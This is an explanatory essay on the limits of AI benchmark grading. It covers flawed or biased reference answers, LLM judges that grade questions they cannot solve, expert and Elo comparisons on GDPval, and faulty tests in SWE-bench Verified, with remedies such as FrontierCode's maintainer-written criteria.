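A second reference can make up for an error in the first if its author doesn't make the same mistake. In the earlier example, 10% of the references were wrong and the grader accepted 95% of correct answers on the other questions, so a perfect solver could expect to score at most 85.5%. Suppose a second author also gets 10% of the references wrong, independently of the first. Both references are then wrong on only 1% of the questions, and the perfect solver's expected score rises to 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%. If the second author instead used the same faulty textbook and made the same mistakes, the expected score would still be 85.5%.

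Even in the favourable case, the wrong references remain in the file. The share of questions with at least one wrong reference rises from 10% to 19%, so the grader will accept a wrong answer on more questions. A solver that repeats all of the first author's mistakes still scores 95%, though its lead over the perfect solver shrinks from 9.5 points to about one. To put the perfect solver ahead, someone has to identify the wrong references and delete them.

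References can share a bias without containing any errors. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) studied this in English-to-German translation in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*. Human translators tend to follow the word order and sentence structure of the original, which produces what linguists call translationese. A translation system that does the same will share more runs of words with the reference than a system that writes natural German.

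Freitag and colleagues had professional linguists translate 1,997 sentences a second time. They then asked other linguists to paraphrase both the existing and the new translations as much as possible without changing the meaning. One headline in the set is about the bells of St. Martin's falling silent as churches in Harlem struggle. The standard German translation also mentions the bells first. One paraphrase starts with the problems of Harlem's churches, which silence the bells.

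They used each set of references to rank 22 translation systems with BLEU, then compared the ranking with that of human raters. A score of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The original reference gave 0.72, the second translation 0.76, and the paraphrase of the original reference 0.79. Using both translations together gave 0.75, as did using all four texts. The four texts did worse than that one paraphrase alone because the paraphrases share few runs of words with any system's output, so BLEU still found most of its matches in the two standard translations.

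The effect was larger for three systems that differed in how natural their German was. The first learned only from pairs of human-translated sentences. The second passed its output through a program that made the German more natural, and the third also learned from a large amount of ordinary German text.

| | Sentence pairs only | With rewriting program | With ordinary German text |
|---|---|---|---|
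| Human rating | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, original reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, best-rated of the four texts for each sentence | 27.2 | 25.8 | 27.5 |
| BLEU, paraphrase of the original | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

Only the paraphrase gives the same order as the human raters, though by tiny margins. Raters gave it 81.8 out of 100 for accuracy, below the original at 85.3 and the set made by choosing the best-rated text for each sentence at 95.3. Freitag and colleagues ask whether a reference that favoured the old style led earlier researchers to discard methods that had improved translation. More references in the same style would not have revealed the mistake.

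### When systems translate better than the reference

These studies could assume that a human reference was at least as good as the machine's work. At the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), expert annotators test this assumption by marking errors in both the human references and the systems' translations. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) compiled the results. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference ranked first in five of the six language pairs with suitable data. In 2024, it ranked first in none of three. The Japanese–Chinese reference came second, the English–Spanish reference came eighth, and the two English–German references came sixth and ninth out of 19. Even if a grader had compared the best English–German system with both references and kept the better match, it would still have been comparing that system with a worse translation.

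Across the three years, between 19% and 87% of the reference segments contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair. Many of these errors are minor. Wrong names are rarer but can be serious, so Kim and colleagues swapped names in good references and scored the same translations again. xCOMET and MetricX, two of the strongest automatic measures, gave the translation a higher score with the corrupted reference in about a quarter of the segments, even though both also use the source text, which contains the correct name. When Kim and colleagues ranked nine systems with the corrupted references, between one and three of the 36 pairs of systems switched order under these two measures.

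They also looked at mistakes that nobody had planted. They treated one of the two English–German references as a translation, kept only the segments where it had no marked errors, and scored it against the other reference. Its average score on chrF, which compares short runs of characters, was 59.9 where the other reference also had no marked errors and 52.2 where the other reference had some. Part of this drop is probably because the sentences in the second group were harder to translate, since a measure that doesn't use the reference also gave lower scores there.

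Systems now do so well on the 2024 texts that little is left to measure. According to *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025), human annotators almost always gave the best system for each language at least 90 points out of 100. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from Cohere, states that differences in xCOMET scores on this test now reflect the metric's bias toward certain words more than actual errors.

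WMT made its 2025 texts harder, but human references didn't regain their lead over machine translations. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human references were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. Automatic scores ranked one system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, first in all but one language pair, but human evaluation placed it well below the best.

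References were still useful for judging individual passages. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared automatic graders with human raters on the same texts. Language models were best at deciding which of two systems was better overall. For scoring single passages, the top three graders were simple measures, including chrF, that compare the translation with a reference. Lavie and colleagues found this surprising and could not fully explain it. The result shows that a reference can help a grader even if it isn't the best translation available.

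For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) encouraged translators to edit machine output when preparing references, and planned to have no human reference for many language pairs. People would judge every system except obvious failures. In the accompanying contest for automatic graders, the references are edited machine translations or machine translations that a program selected, which WMT calls pseudo-references. An editor who starts from a machine draft will probably keep much of its wording, so the edited references may favour systems that translate like the one that produced the draft.

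### Trusting a match more than a mismatch

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found large gaps in the reference lists for questions with short factual answers, even though a fact has fewer correct forms than a translated sentence. They had a language model compare 624 answers with the stored lists and checked its verdicts against those of human annotators. The model wrongly accepted 5 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the list was incomplete.

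Looser matching rejects fewer correct answers but can accept incorrect ones. In a smaller sample with 115 correct and 26 incorrect answers, exact matching rejected 48 of the correct answers and accepted none of the incorrect ones. A grader that accepted any answer containing a reference rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted 2 incorrect ones. Feng and colleagues also audited the reference lists for 52 questions and found that 11 were partly wrong.

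A grader that compares answers with references tends to be more reliable when it marks an answer right than when it marks one wrong. EVOUNA is a collection of answers from five systems to trivia and search questions, each marked right or wrong by comparison with references. Feng and colleagues had annotators look up the facts for a sample of 400 answers. They estimated that about 4% of the answers marked right were wrong, while about 30% of those marked wrong were right. A match is good evidence that an answer is right because there are so many possible wrong answers that one seldom matches a reference by accident. A mismatch may only mean that the references don't include every correct answer. A match would be weaker evidence on multiple-choice questions, where guesses often match, and it is misleading when the model and the reference repeat the same popular mistake.

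Feng and colleagues therefore built a grader that treats the two cases differently. A language model first writes Wikipedia searches and condenses the results into a short note of facts. It sees only the question at this stage, so the answer can't influence which evidence it finds. A judge then compares the answer with the references. If they match, the answer gets full marks unless it also contains a serious error. If they don't, the judge consults the note, and uses its own knowledge only if the answer is different from every reference and the note doesn't settle it.

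Retrieved facts helped most where the references were incomplete. On 26 answers that EVOUNA had marked wrong but annotators found correct, judges with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. In the final test on new questions, correct answers lost an average of 0.08 points with the new grader and 0.16 to 0.20 with three judges that saw only references. The new grader gave incorrect answers 0.07 points, about the same as the most lenient of the three judges but more than the strictest, which gave 0.03.

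The extra evidence made grading worse when the references were already good. On answers that EVOUNA had marked right, the strictest of the reference-only judges was more accurate than the new grader, at about a quarter of the cost. The new grader also depends on Wikipedia, and even for these general-knowledge questions, the retrieved passages were not enough to settle 212 out of 998. Few research-level physics questions would have a page that answers them, and a page can be as wrong or outdated as a stored reference.

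### Which part of the ceiling rises

Using several reference answers recovers marks that a perfect solver would lose for wording an answer differently or for giving another valid answer, if the developers thought of that answer. The gain can be large, as it was on DailyDialog. When a reference is wrong, having several recovers the lost mark only if another reference author got the question right, and the wrong answer still earns the mark too.

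A grader that compares answers with several references cannot reward an answer for being better than all of them. Under the maximum rule, which scores an answer against its closest reference, an ordinary similarity measure gives the highest possible score to a word-for-word copy of any reference. An answer that improves on the references has to differ from them, and at best it loses no points for the difference. Adding the improved answer to the references fixes this for that one answer, but only after somebody has recognised that it is better. To credit good answers that nobody has written yet, developers need some other description of what makes an answer good, such as a list of criteria that many different answers can meet, or a grader that works without stored answers.

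## Judging with no reference answer

A judge with no reference can either score a single answer or rank several. Ito and colleagues call these absolute evaluation and ranking evaluation.

To score a single answer, developers give the judge the question, the answer and a scale, such as 1 to 10. The judge usually writes some reasoning and then a number, and the benchmark score is the average over all questions. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that the number can change when the same judge scores the same answer again, and that most numbers bunch near the top of the scale, so many answers tie. One proposed remedy is to average the numbers on the scale, weighted by the probability the judge model assigns to each. If it gives 8 a probability of 60% and 9 a probability of 40%, the answer gets 8.4. This separates answers that would otherwise tie, but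 it doesn't give the judge any more information about the subject.

A pairwise judge sees the question and two answers, A and B, and replies with A, B or a tie. Some models favour whichever answer comes first, so developers often run each pair twice and swap the order the second time. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) record a tie if the two verdicts differ, so a judge that always picks the first answer produces only ties. They took the swap from Zheng and colleagues (2023), who published MT-Bench, an early benchmark with language models as judges.

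### From choices to ratings

A win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins, often with each tie counted as half a win. When there are many models, developers can turn the results into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. On the usual scale, a model rated D points above its opponent should take this share of the points between them:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64%, and a lead of 400 points to 91%.

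A win rate can't exceed 100%, but when a model gets close, developers can compare it with a stronger opponent. Ratings have no maximum, because a model that keeps beating the leader moves above it. An answer better than anything the developers had in mind can therefore win.

It wins only if the judge notices that it is better. Suppose a model's answer really is the better one on a share w of the tasks, and the judge picks the better answer with probability a. Leaving ties aside, the earlier formula for an imperfect grader gives

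observed win rate = w × a + (1 − w) × (1 − a)

If a model is better than its opponent on every task, w is 1 and its win rate is a. With a judge that is right 80% of the time, the model wins 80% of these comparisons, however large its lead, so direct comparisons can't put it more than about 240 Elo points above that opponent. To climb further, it has to beat stronger opponents, which works only while the judge can still tell strong answers apart. Once the judge is guessing, a is 0.5 and the ratings level off. If the judge starts choosing by layout instead, the ratings may keep rising, but they will measure layout.

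### Is checking easier than answering?

The argument for using judges without a reference is that they may recognise a correct answer they could not have written. For example, someone looking for the two prime factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order fails 22 times before reaching 83, which gives 83 × 97. Checking that answer takes one multiplication and a quick check that two numbers below 100 are prime. With three-digit factors, the search is about seven times as long, but the check still needs only one multiplication. A judge that would never have found the factors can still grade them correctly, because everything it needs for the check is in the answer.

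In a lease calculation from Krumdick and colleagues' own benchmark, by contrast, Abigail leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each lease year, and the question is how the lease affects her accounts for 2023. The total of $21,000, spread evenly, comes to $10,500 a year. Only nine months of the lease fall in 2023, so the expense is $7,875, of which she still owes $4,875. An answer that overlooks the April start charges the full $10,500 and reports $7,500 owed. Its arithmetic is right, so the judge has to notice that a step is missing to reject it, and a judge that can do that could probably have answered the question.

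A false step is easier to miss in a long argument. Correct steps can also be misjudged: if a judge wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps, independently of one another, it will find fault with about 45% of correct 60-step proofs. Developers could tell the judge to be more lenient, but it would then miss more false steps.

Many tasks lie somewhere between these cases. Ito and colleagues cite work by Agrawal and colleagues (2021) suggesting that a translation model can correctly rank other systems that translate better than it does on average. This is plausible because a weaker translator still gets many sentences right and can spot a stronger system's mistakes in those sentences. Grading answers to questions that the judge itself gets wrong is a harder test.

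### Questions the judge gets wrong

Krumdick and colleagues ran that test with 200 questions. Financial professionals wrote 160 on business and finance, spending about an hour on each question and its answer, and the other 40 were maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered every question. Three people marked each of the 1,200 answers and were told to fail any answer that was even partly wrong. The researchers set aside the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict.

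Five of the six models then served as judges. In the pairwise test, each pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| GPT-4o choosing between two answers | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
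| Questions it had answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Questions it had answered incorrectly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

If there were no ties, 0.78 would mean picking the correct answer about 89% of the time, and 0.30 would mean picking it about 65% of the time. On questions GPT-4o can't solve, a perfect solver would then win only about 65% of its comparisons with an opponent that is always wrong.

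With a human-written reference, GPT-4o's agreement on these questions rose to 0.83, which suggests that its lower agreement came mostly from lacking the right answer, not from the questions being harder to grade. Even Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, reached 0.63 with a human reference on the questions it had missed.

A kappa of 0.30 is still somewhat consistent with the argument that checking is easier, since GPT-4o did better than chance on questions it couldn't answer. Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.39, but Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, scored −0.08, no better than guessing. Scoring single answers was harder, and without a reference, GPT-4o's agreement on the questions it had missed was only 0.16.

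The judges in this study are all old models, and today's would answer far more of its questions. The gap still matters for new benchmarks, because developers fill them with questions that current models fail. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most evaluations either treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or rely on rough fixes, such as asking the judge several times. Like the correction by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, its method builds the judge's error rates into the estimate of a model's score. It can also let those rates differ between groups of answers. By Krumdick and colleagues' figures, separate rates are essential, because an error rate measured on easy questions would badly understate the errors on hard ones.

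### Giving the judge its own answer

Another possible fix is to have the judge solve the problem itself before grading an answer. Lin, Wei and colleagues tested this in *Do Before You Judge* (2025) with 11 judge models on 21 sets of tasks. After answering the question, the judge receives its own answer as a reference, together with the answer to be graded, and replies "correct" or "incorrect".

In one example, Leo has 20 apples, gives half to his sister, buys 12 more and uses 5 in a pie. A judge that works out that 17 are left will catch an answer of 11, but a judge that gets 11 itself will probably pass that answer and fail the correct one.

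On MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the method improved grading once the judge could answer more than half the questions, though Lin and colleagues don't expect the same threshold on other datasets. GPT-4o follows the same pattern in the table above. Its own answer raised its agreement from 0.78 to 0.86 when that answer was right and lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 when it was wrong.

The single-reference ceiling, r × s, applies to this procedure too, because the judge writes a reference for each question. The share of right references, r, is now the judge's accuracy. GPT-4o answered 68.1% of the finance questions correctly. If it graded strictly against its own answers, a perfect solver's expected score would be at most 68.1%, while a model that repeated GPT-4o's answers could score 100%.

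When judges graded without their own answers as references, Lin and colleagues found only a weak link between answering and judging, which seems to contradict Krumdick and colleagues. Every judge did grade better on the questions it had answered correctly, which fits Krumdick and colleagues' results, but those were mostly easier questions, on which the other models were also more often right. The judges also tended to call answers correct, passing on average 11 to 22 more in every 100 than they should have, and lenient judges make fewer mistakes where most answers are right. After Lin and colleagues controlled for whether the graded answer was correct, the correlation between answering and judging was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never above 0.5. When judges had their own answers as references, it rose above 0.5 in 22 of the 33.

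In Krumdick and colleagues' pairwise test, one answer in every pair was wrong, so judges could not do better by being lenient. That probably explains much of the difference between the studies, though they also used different tasks and judges.

A judge's answer becomes a much better reference once someone has checked it. When Krumdick and colleagues gave all five judges GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed as correct, average agreement was 0.61. It was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.46 with no reference. Unchecked answers are risky even on a well-known benchmark. GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's references for the 40 maths and reasoning questions, and 15 of those references had a wrong result or faulty reasoning.

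### A professional as the opponent

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, asks human judges to compare a model's work with a person's. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work and supplied a finished product for each. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

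Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one of the tasks, in which an audio technician has to draw a one-page stage plot for a five-piece touring band. The plot must show the microphones, amplifiers and monitors, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. Two competent technicians would draw different plots, so comparing an answer with a single stored plot would make little sense.

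For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compare the work. An expert receives the request, any accompanying files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, then ranks them and explains the ranking. A model can win, tie or lose against the professional. If the professional's stage plot leaves out the connection box that the bass player's accordion needs, a model that includes the box can win for that reason. A grader that used the professional's plot as the answer key would count the box as a discrepancy.

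Checking an answer is easier than producing one here, since a comparison takes an expert just over an hour. Grading each model still takes roughly 2,000 hours of expert time, because OpenAI collected three attempts per task and had three people grade each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

The experts often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues count a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and define agreement as 1 minus the difference between two experts' verdicts. Agreement averaged 71%, compared with 50% for coin flips. If there were no ties and every expert were equally likely to pick the better work, 71% agreement would mean each picked it about 82% of the time. A model that did better work on every task would then win only about 82% of its comparisons. The limit is probably higher for a model with a large lead, because experts agree more when the difference is obvious.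 Some disagreements may also be about taste, where neither expert is wrong.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that human labels may not be reliable enough to serve as ground truth for testing judge models, and that models trained on such labels inherit their biases. A judge that disagrees with one expert on a GDPval task may well agree with another.

In the original study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. By April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures count a tie as a win, so a model with 40 wins, 20 ties and 40 losses would score 60% despite only matching the professionals. Still, GPT-5.5 lost only about 15% of its comparisons, which leaves little room to show that a later model is better.

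Patwardhan and colleagues foresaw this and suggested replacing the professional with increasingly strong models. Published results have moved in that direction. OpenAI's July announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), lists Elo ratings from contests between models but no win rate against professionals. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave no GDPval score.

### What else wins a comparison

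Claude Opus 4.1 came first with GDPval's experts mainly because of its formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint files but 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 won 22%. The tasks also differ between file types, so layout may not explain the whole gap.

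OpenAI then instructed GPT-5 to check its work for errors and to look at its documents as images before submitting them. The new instructions eliminated the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, and raised its win rate by five percentage points. The gain is fair, because a client would care about black squares in a report, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5 had become better at accounting.

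The usual precaution against length bias is to tell the judge to ignore length. A sample prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) tells the judge to ignore the length of the answers, their order and the names of the assistants. But it also asks the judge to consider depth and level of detail, which longer answers tend to have more of, so a judge following that instruction could end up favoring longer answers. Other researchers correct the scores afterwards. Krumdick and colleagues mention a 2024 method by Dubois and colleagues that adjusts win rates for length.

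Judges also favour their own answers. In Krumdick and colleagues' tests, models passed more incorrect answers when they had written them, and the gap was largest when they had no reference or only one they had written themselves. A human-written reference reduced the gap. Some of this preference may come from shared mistakes rather than favouritism, since a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it grades has no basis for marking it wrong.

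The problem affects newer models too. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automatic grader for GDPval from GPT-5, and its verdicts matched the experts' less well on work from OpenAI's stronger models. Even with the labels removed, the experts could have guessed whose work they were grading, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

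### The same tasks without the experts

OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time, so the grader's margin over chance was about three-quarters of the experts'. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't handle them reliably, for example when the work needed internet access or a programming language other than Python. OpenAI still recommends using human experts for grading.

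Judge models have also had trouble grading expert legal work. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) found that a language model's marks differed substantially from an examining committee's on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts.

Artificial Analysis runs GDPval's 220 tasks without human graders. It gives models web access and a computer, has language models compare the results in pairs, and converts the verdicts into Elo ratings. The first version had a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* reports that a rotating panel of three models replaced it in June 2026, and that the new scale put the professionals' work at about 1,000 points. A panel reduces the effect of one judge's preference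 for its own answers, but it doesn't correct mistakes that all three share.

OpenAI's July table gives ratings on that scale for two models that also have a win rate against professionals. GPT-5.5 was rated 1,494, which on the usual Elo scale implies about 94% of the points against the professionals. It won or tied only 84.9% of its comparisons, and counting ties as half would lower that figure. Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 962, slightly below the professionals, yet it won or tied 67.3%. Both measures rank GPT-5.5 higher, but the ratings put the two models much further apart. The setups differed, and ties could explain some of Gemini's discrepancy. Still, a rating above 1,000 is weak evidence of how often an expert would prefer the model's work.

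The current version, 2.1, fixes one DeepSeek model at 1,600 points instead. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of these three could easily change. A nine-point lead means an expected share of about 51%.

For AA-Briefcase, a newer benchmark of office work, Artificial Analysis uses pairwise judging only for the quality of the analysis and the presentation. Separate pass-or-fail checks cover whether the model followed its instructions, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions, so whoever writes the checks has to know the right conclusions.

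## Running the output: tests and proof checkers

When the output is a program, a computer can check it by running it. SWE-bench, released in 2023, grades repairs to real software this way. It uses issues, which are bug reports or feature requests, from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each issue comes with a pull request, a change that a contributor submitted to resolve the issue and that the project accepted. A model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, which is a set of edits to the code.

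The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives their names:

- Fail-to-Pass tests fail on the old code and pass once a patch fixes the issue.
- Pass-to-Pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so a failure means that the patch has broken something else.

A patch has to pass every test in both sets. If it fixes the bug but breaks one unrelated feature that the tests cover, it gets no credit.

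The benchmark also includes the contributor's own patch, known as the gold patch, but the grader doesn't compare the model's patch with it. A model can fix the bug in a different file, with a different algorithm or in a tenth of the lines, and still get full marks, even if nobody on the project had thought of that solution. But a patch that improves on the gold patch scores no higher than one that equals it.

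### Wrong programs that pass

Tests try only some of the inputs that a program will meet. If a program gives the wrong result on a share p of inputs, and the grader picks n inputs at random, the program passes every test with probability

P(pass) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A program that is wrong on 2% of inputs passes 50 tests with probability 0.36 and 200 tests with probability 0.018. Rarer faults take many more tests to catch. A program that is wrong on 0.1% of inputs passes 200 tests with probability 0.82, and reducing that probability to 0.01 takes about 4,600 tests.

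These lenient errors raise the scores of weaker models. Suppose a model solves half the tasks, and its programs for the rest are each wrong on 2% of inputs. It scores 68% with 50 tests per task and 51% with 200. A perfect solver scores 100% either way, so weak tests make it harder to tell a perfect solver from a worse one.

Programmers usually choose test inputs where they expect mistakes rather than picking them at random, so a few good tests can reveal more than hundreds of random ones. One list of decimals is enough to expose Program C, the median function that drops everything after the decimal point. But Program C would pass any number of tests that use whole numbers, so the formula is far too optimistic when the test author has overlooked a kind of input.

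In 2023, Liu and colleagues released EvalPlus, which gave HumanEval's problems about 80 times as many tests and caught many incorrect programs that had passed the original ones. Software can generate thousands of inputs, but each test also needs the correct output. EvalPlus got these outputs by running reference solutions, so a correct program could still fail if the reference solution had a mistake.

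### Right programs that fail

A contributor who fixes a bug usually writes tests for that particular fix, so the tests may require details that other correct fixes don't share.

OpenAI tried to remove such problems from SWE-bench in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many tests rejected correct solutions and that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training.

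The evidence about the tests comes from an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
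| Tests check features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |

One of the problems comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for pylint's diagrams to show type hints, the notes programmers add to indicate what kind of value a variable holds. The contributor's fix added a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. If a model names its function something else, Python can't load the test file, and the patch fails even if the diagrams are right.

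Another problem comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. The contributor's pull request resolved three issues with a single function, but the benchmark's description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them and the other 418 problems were sound, a perfect solver would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's decision, so there was little room to measure further progress. The true limit could be lower, since OpenAI didn't audit 362 of the problems, or higher, since some flawed problems were very difficult but not impossible to pass.

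Epoch AI had more confidence in the benchmark and estimated that only 5% to 10% of its problems were faulty. This was partly because the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, had merged a fix for every issue. Those merges are good evidence that the gold patches work, but little evidence of whether the tests are fair to a different patch. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

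A model can pass an unfair test if it has memorised the missing detail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description didn't mention. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then tested for memorisation directly and found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce gold patches or exact details of some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID. When a description omits a required detail, a model that has memorised the project's history can therefore score higher than a better programmer who has only the description.

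OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found faults in 200 of the 731 public tasks. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, found faults in 249.

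Yet the best pass rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By the engineers' count, a model that failed every broken task could score at most about 66%. Lax tests explain part of the gap. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete patch could pass. Passing all of these tasks would raise the maximum to only about 75%, so the best model must also have passed some tasks with unfair tests or misleading instructions, perhaps by guessing or remembering what the tests required.

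OpenAI traces these faults to both benchmarks reusing material from open-source projects. Contributors write tests to confirm a particular change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers, and have no reason to allow for every other way of making it. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

### What maintainers would accept

A patch may rightly pass its tests and still not be good enough to use. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five models. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch.

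The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, even though all of them were already part of the project. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the models' pass rates on the tests, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half the AI patches that pass the tests.

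Some of the rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to check. Others broke unrelated code or did not properly fix the issue, so the tests made lenient errors by passing them.

The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the models because they had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. However, METR also helped the models by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for current models.

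METR found fewer cases of tests rejecting correct patches than OpenAI's audit might suggest. The 31 patches that failed the tests covered 27 issues, and the maintainers judged a failed patch valid on only one issue. With so small a sample, the true rate could be as high as about 19%. The two studies also measured different things. OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a correct patch, on problems chosen because a model kept failing them, while METR looked at whether the failed patches were correct. Many of those patches may have faced unfair tests and also had real faults.

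### Grading for a merge

FrontierCode, from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tries to build the maintainers' standards into the benchmark. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe the first version, released in June. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and the criteria for grading them, and spent more than 40 hours on each task. The grader combines several kinds of check:

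| What the grader checks | How it does so |
|---|---|
| The patch solves the problem | Runs tests, in some cases after a language model has adapted them to the patch |
| The patch breaks nothing and meets the formatting rules | Runs the project's build and checking commands |
| The model's own tests can detect the bug | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
| The patch changes only what it needs to | Checks which files changed and by how much |
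| The code is readable and fits the project | Asks a language model to judge it against a written criterion |

Adapting the tests would help with the pylint problem, because a language model could replace `get_annotation` with whatever name the patch uses. But a careless adaptation could hide a real fault. The check on the model's own tests isn't enough by itself, because a test that fails on every program would satisfy it.

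The maintainers mark some criteria as blockers, meaning they would refuse to merge a patch that didn't meet them. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria that it meets.

Blockers can rule out code that works. One task asks the model to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a C++ project. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently printed the first line with the new function and sent the rest directly to the standard error stream, where error messages normally go. The user sees the same message, but the patch fails because a later change to `LOG_WARNING` could send the two parts to different places. The objection is sensible, but another maintainer might have merged the patch and asked for a correction later. METR's maintainers, after all, rejected about a third of the human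 patches that their own projects had accepted.

Lu and colleagues checked for grading criteria that were too loose or too strict. Each task's author had to try to get a deliberately wrong solution past the grading, then write a valid solution unlike the stored one to see whether it failed. The author also wrote four solutions of different quality to check that their scores were spread out. Cognition reports an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but describes it in one place as fewer wrong solutions accepted and in another as fewer grading errors of both kinds. The grading could still reject a valid solution that neither the author nor the reviewers thought to try.

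Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) describes a harder version with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. This version puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the instructions don't state but a programmer could infer. For example, if the instructions report a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the model is expected to fix both.

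OpenAI treated unstated requirements as a flaw in SWE-bench Verified, while Cognition tests for them on purpose. But OpenAI's later audit objected only to requirements that a programmer couldn't reasonably infer, so the two positions are closer than they look. Most programmers would probably agree that the second copy of a bug needs fixing, and that nobody could infer the name `get_annotation`. It is harder to say whether a programmer should infer the warning messages, so the score there depends on the maintainer who wrote the blocker.

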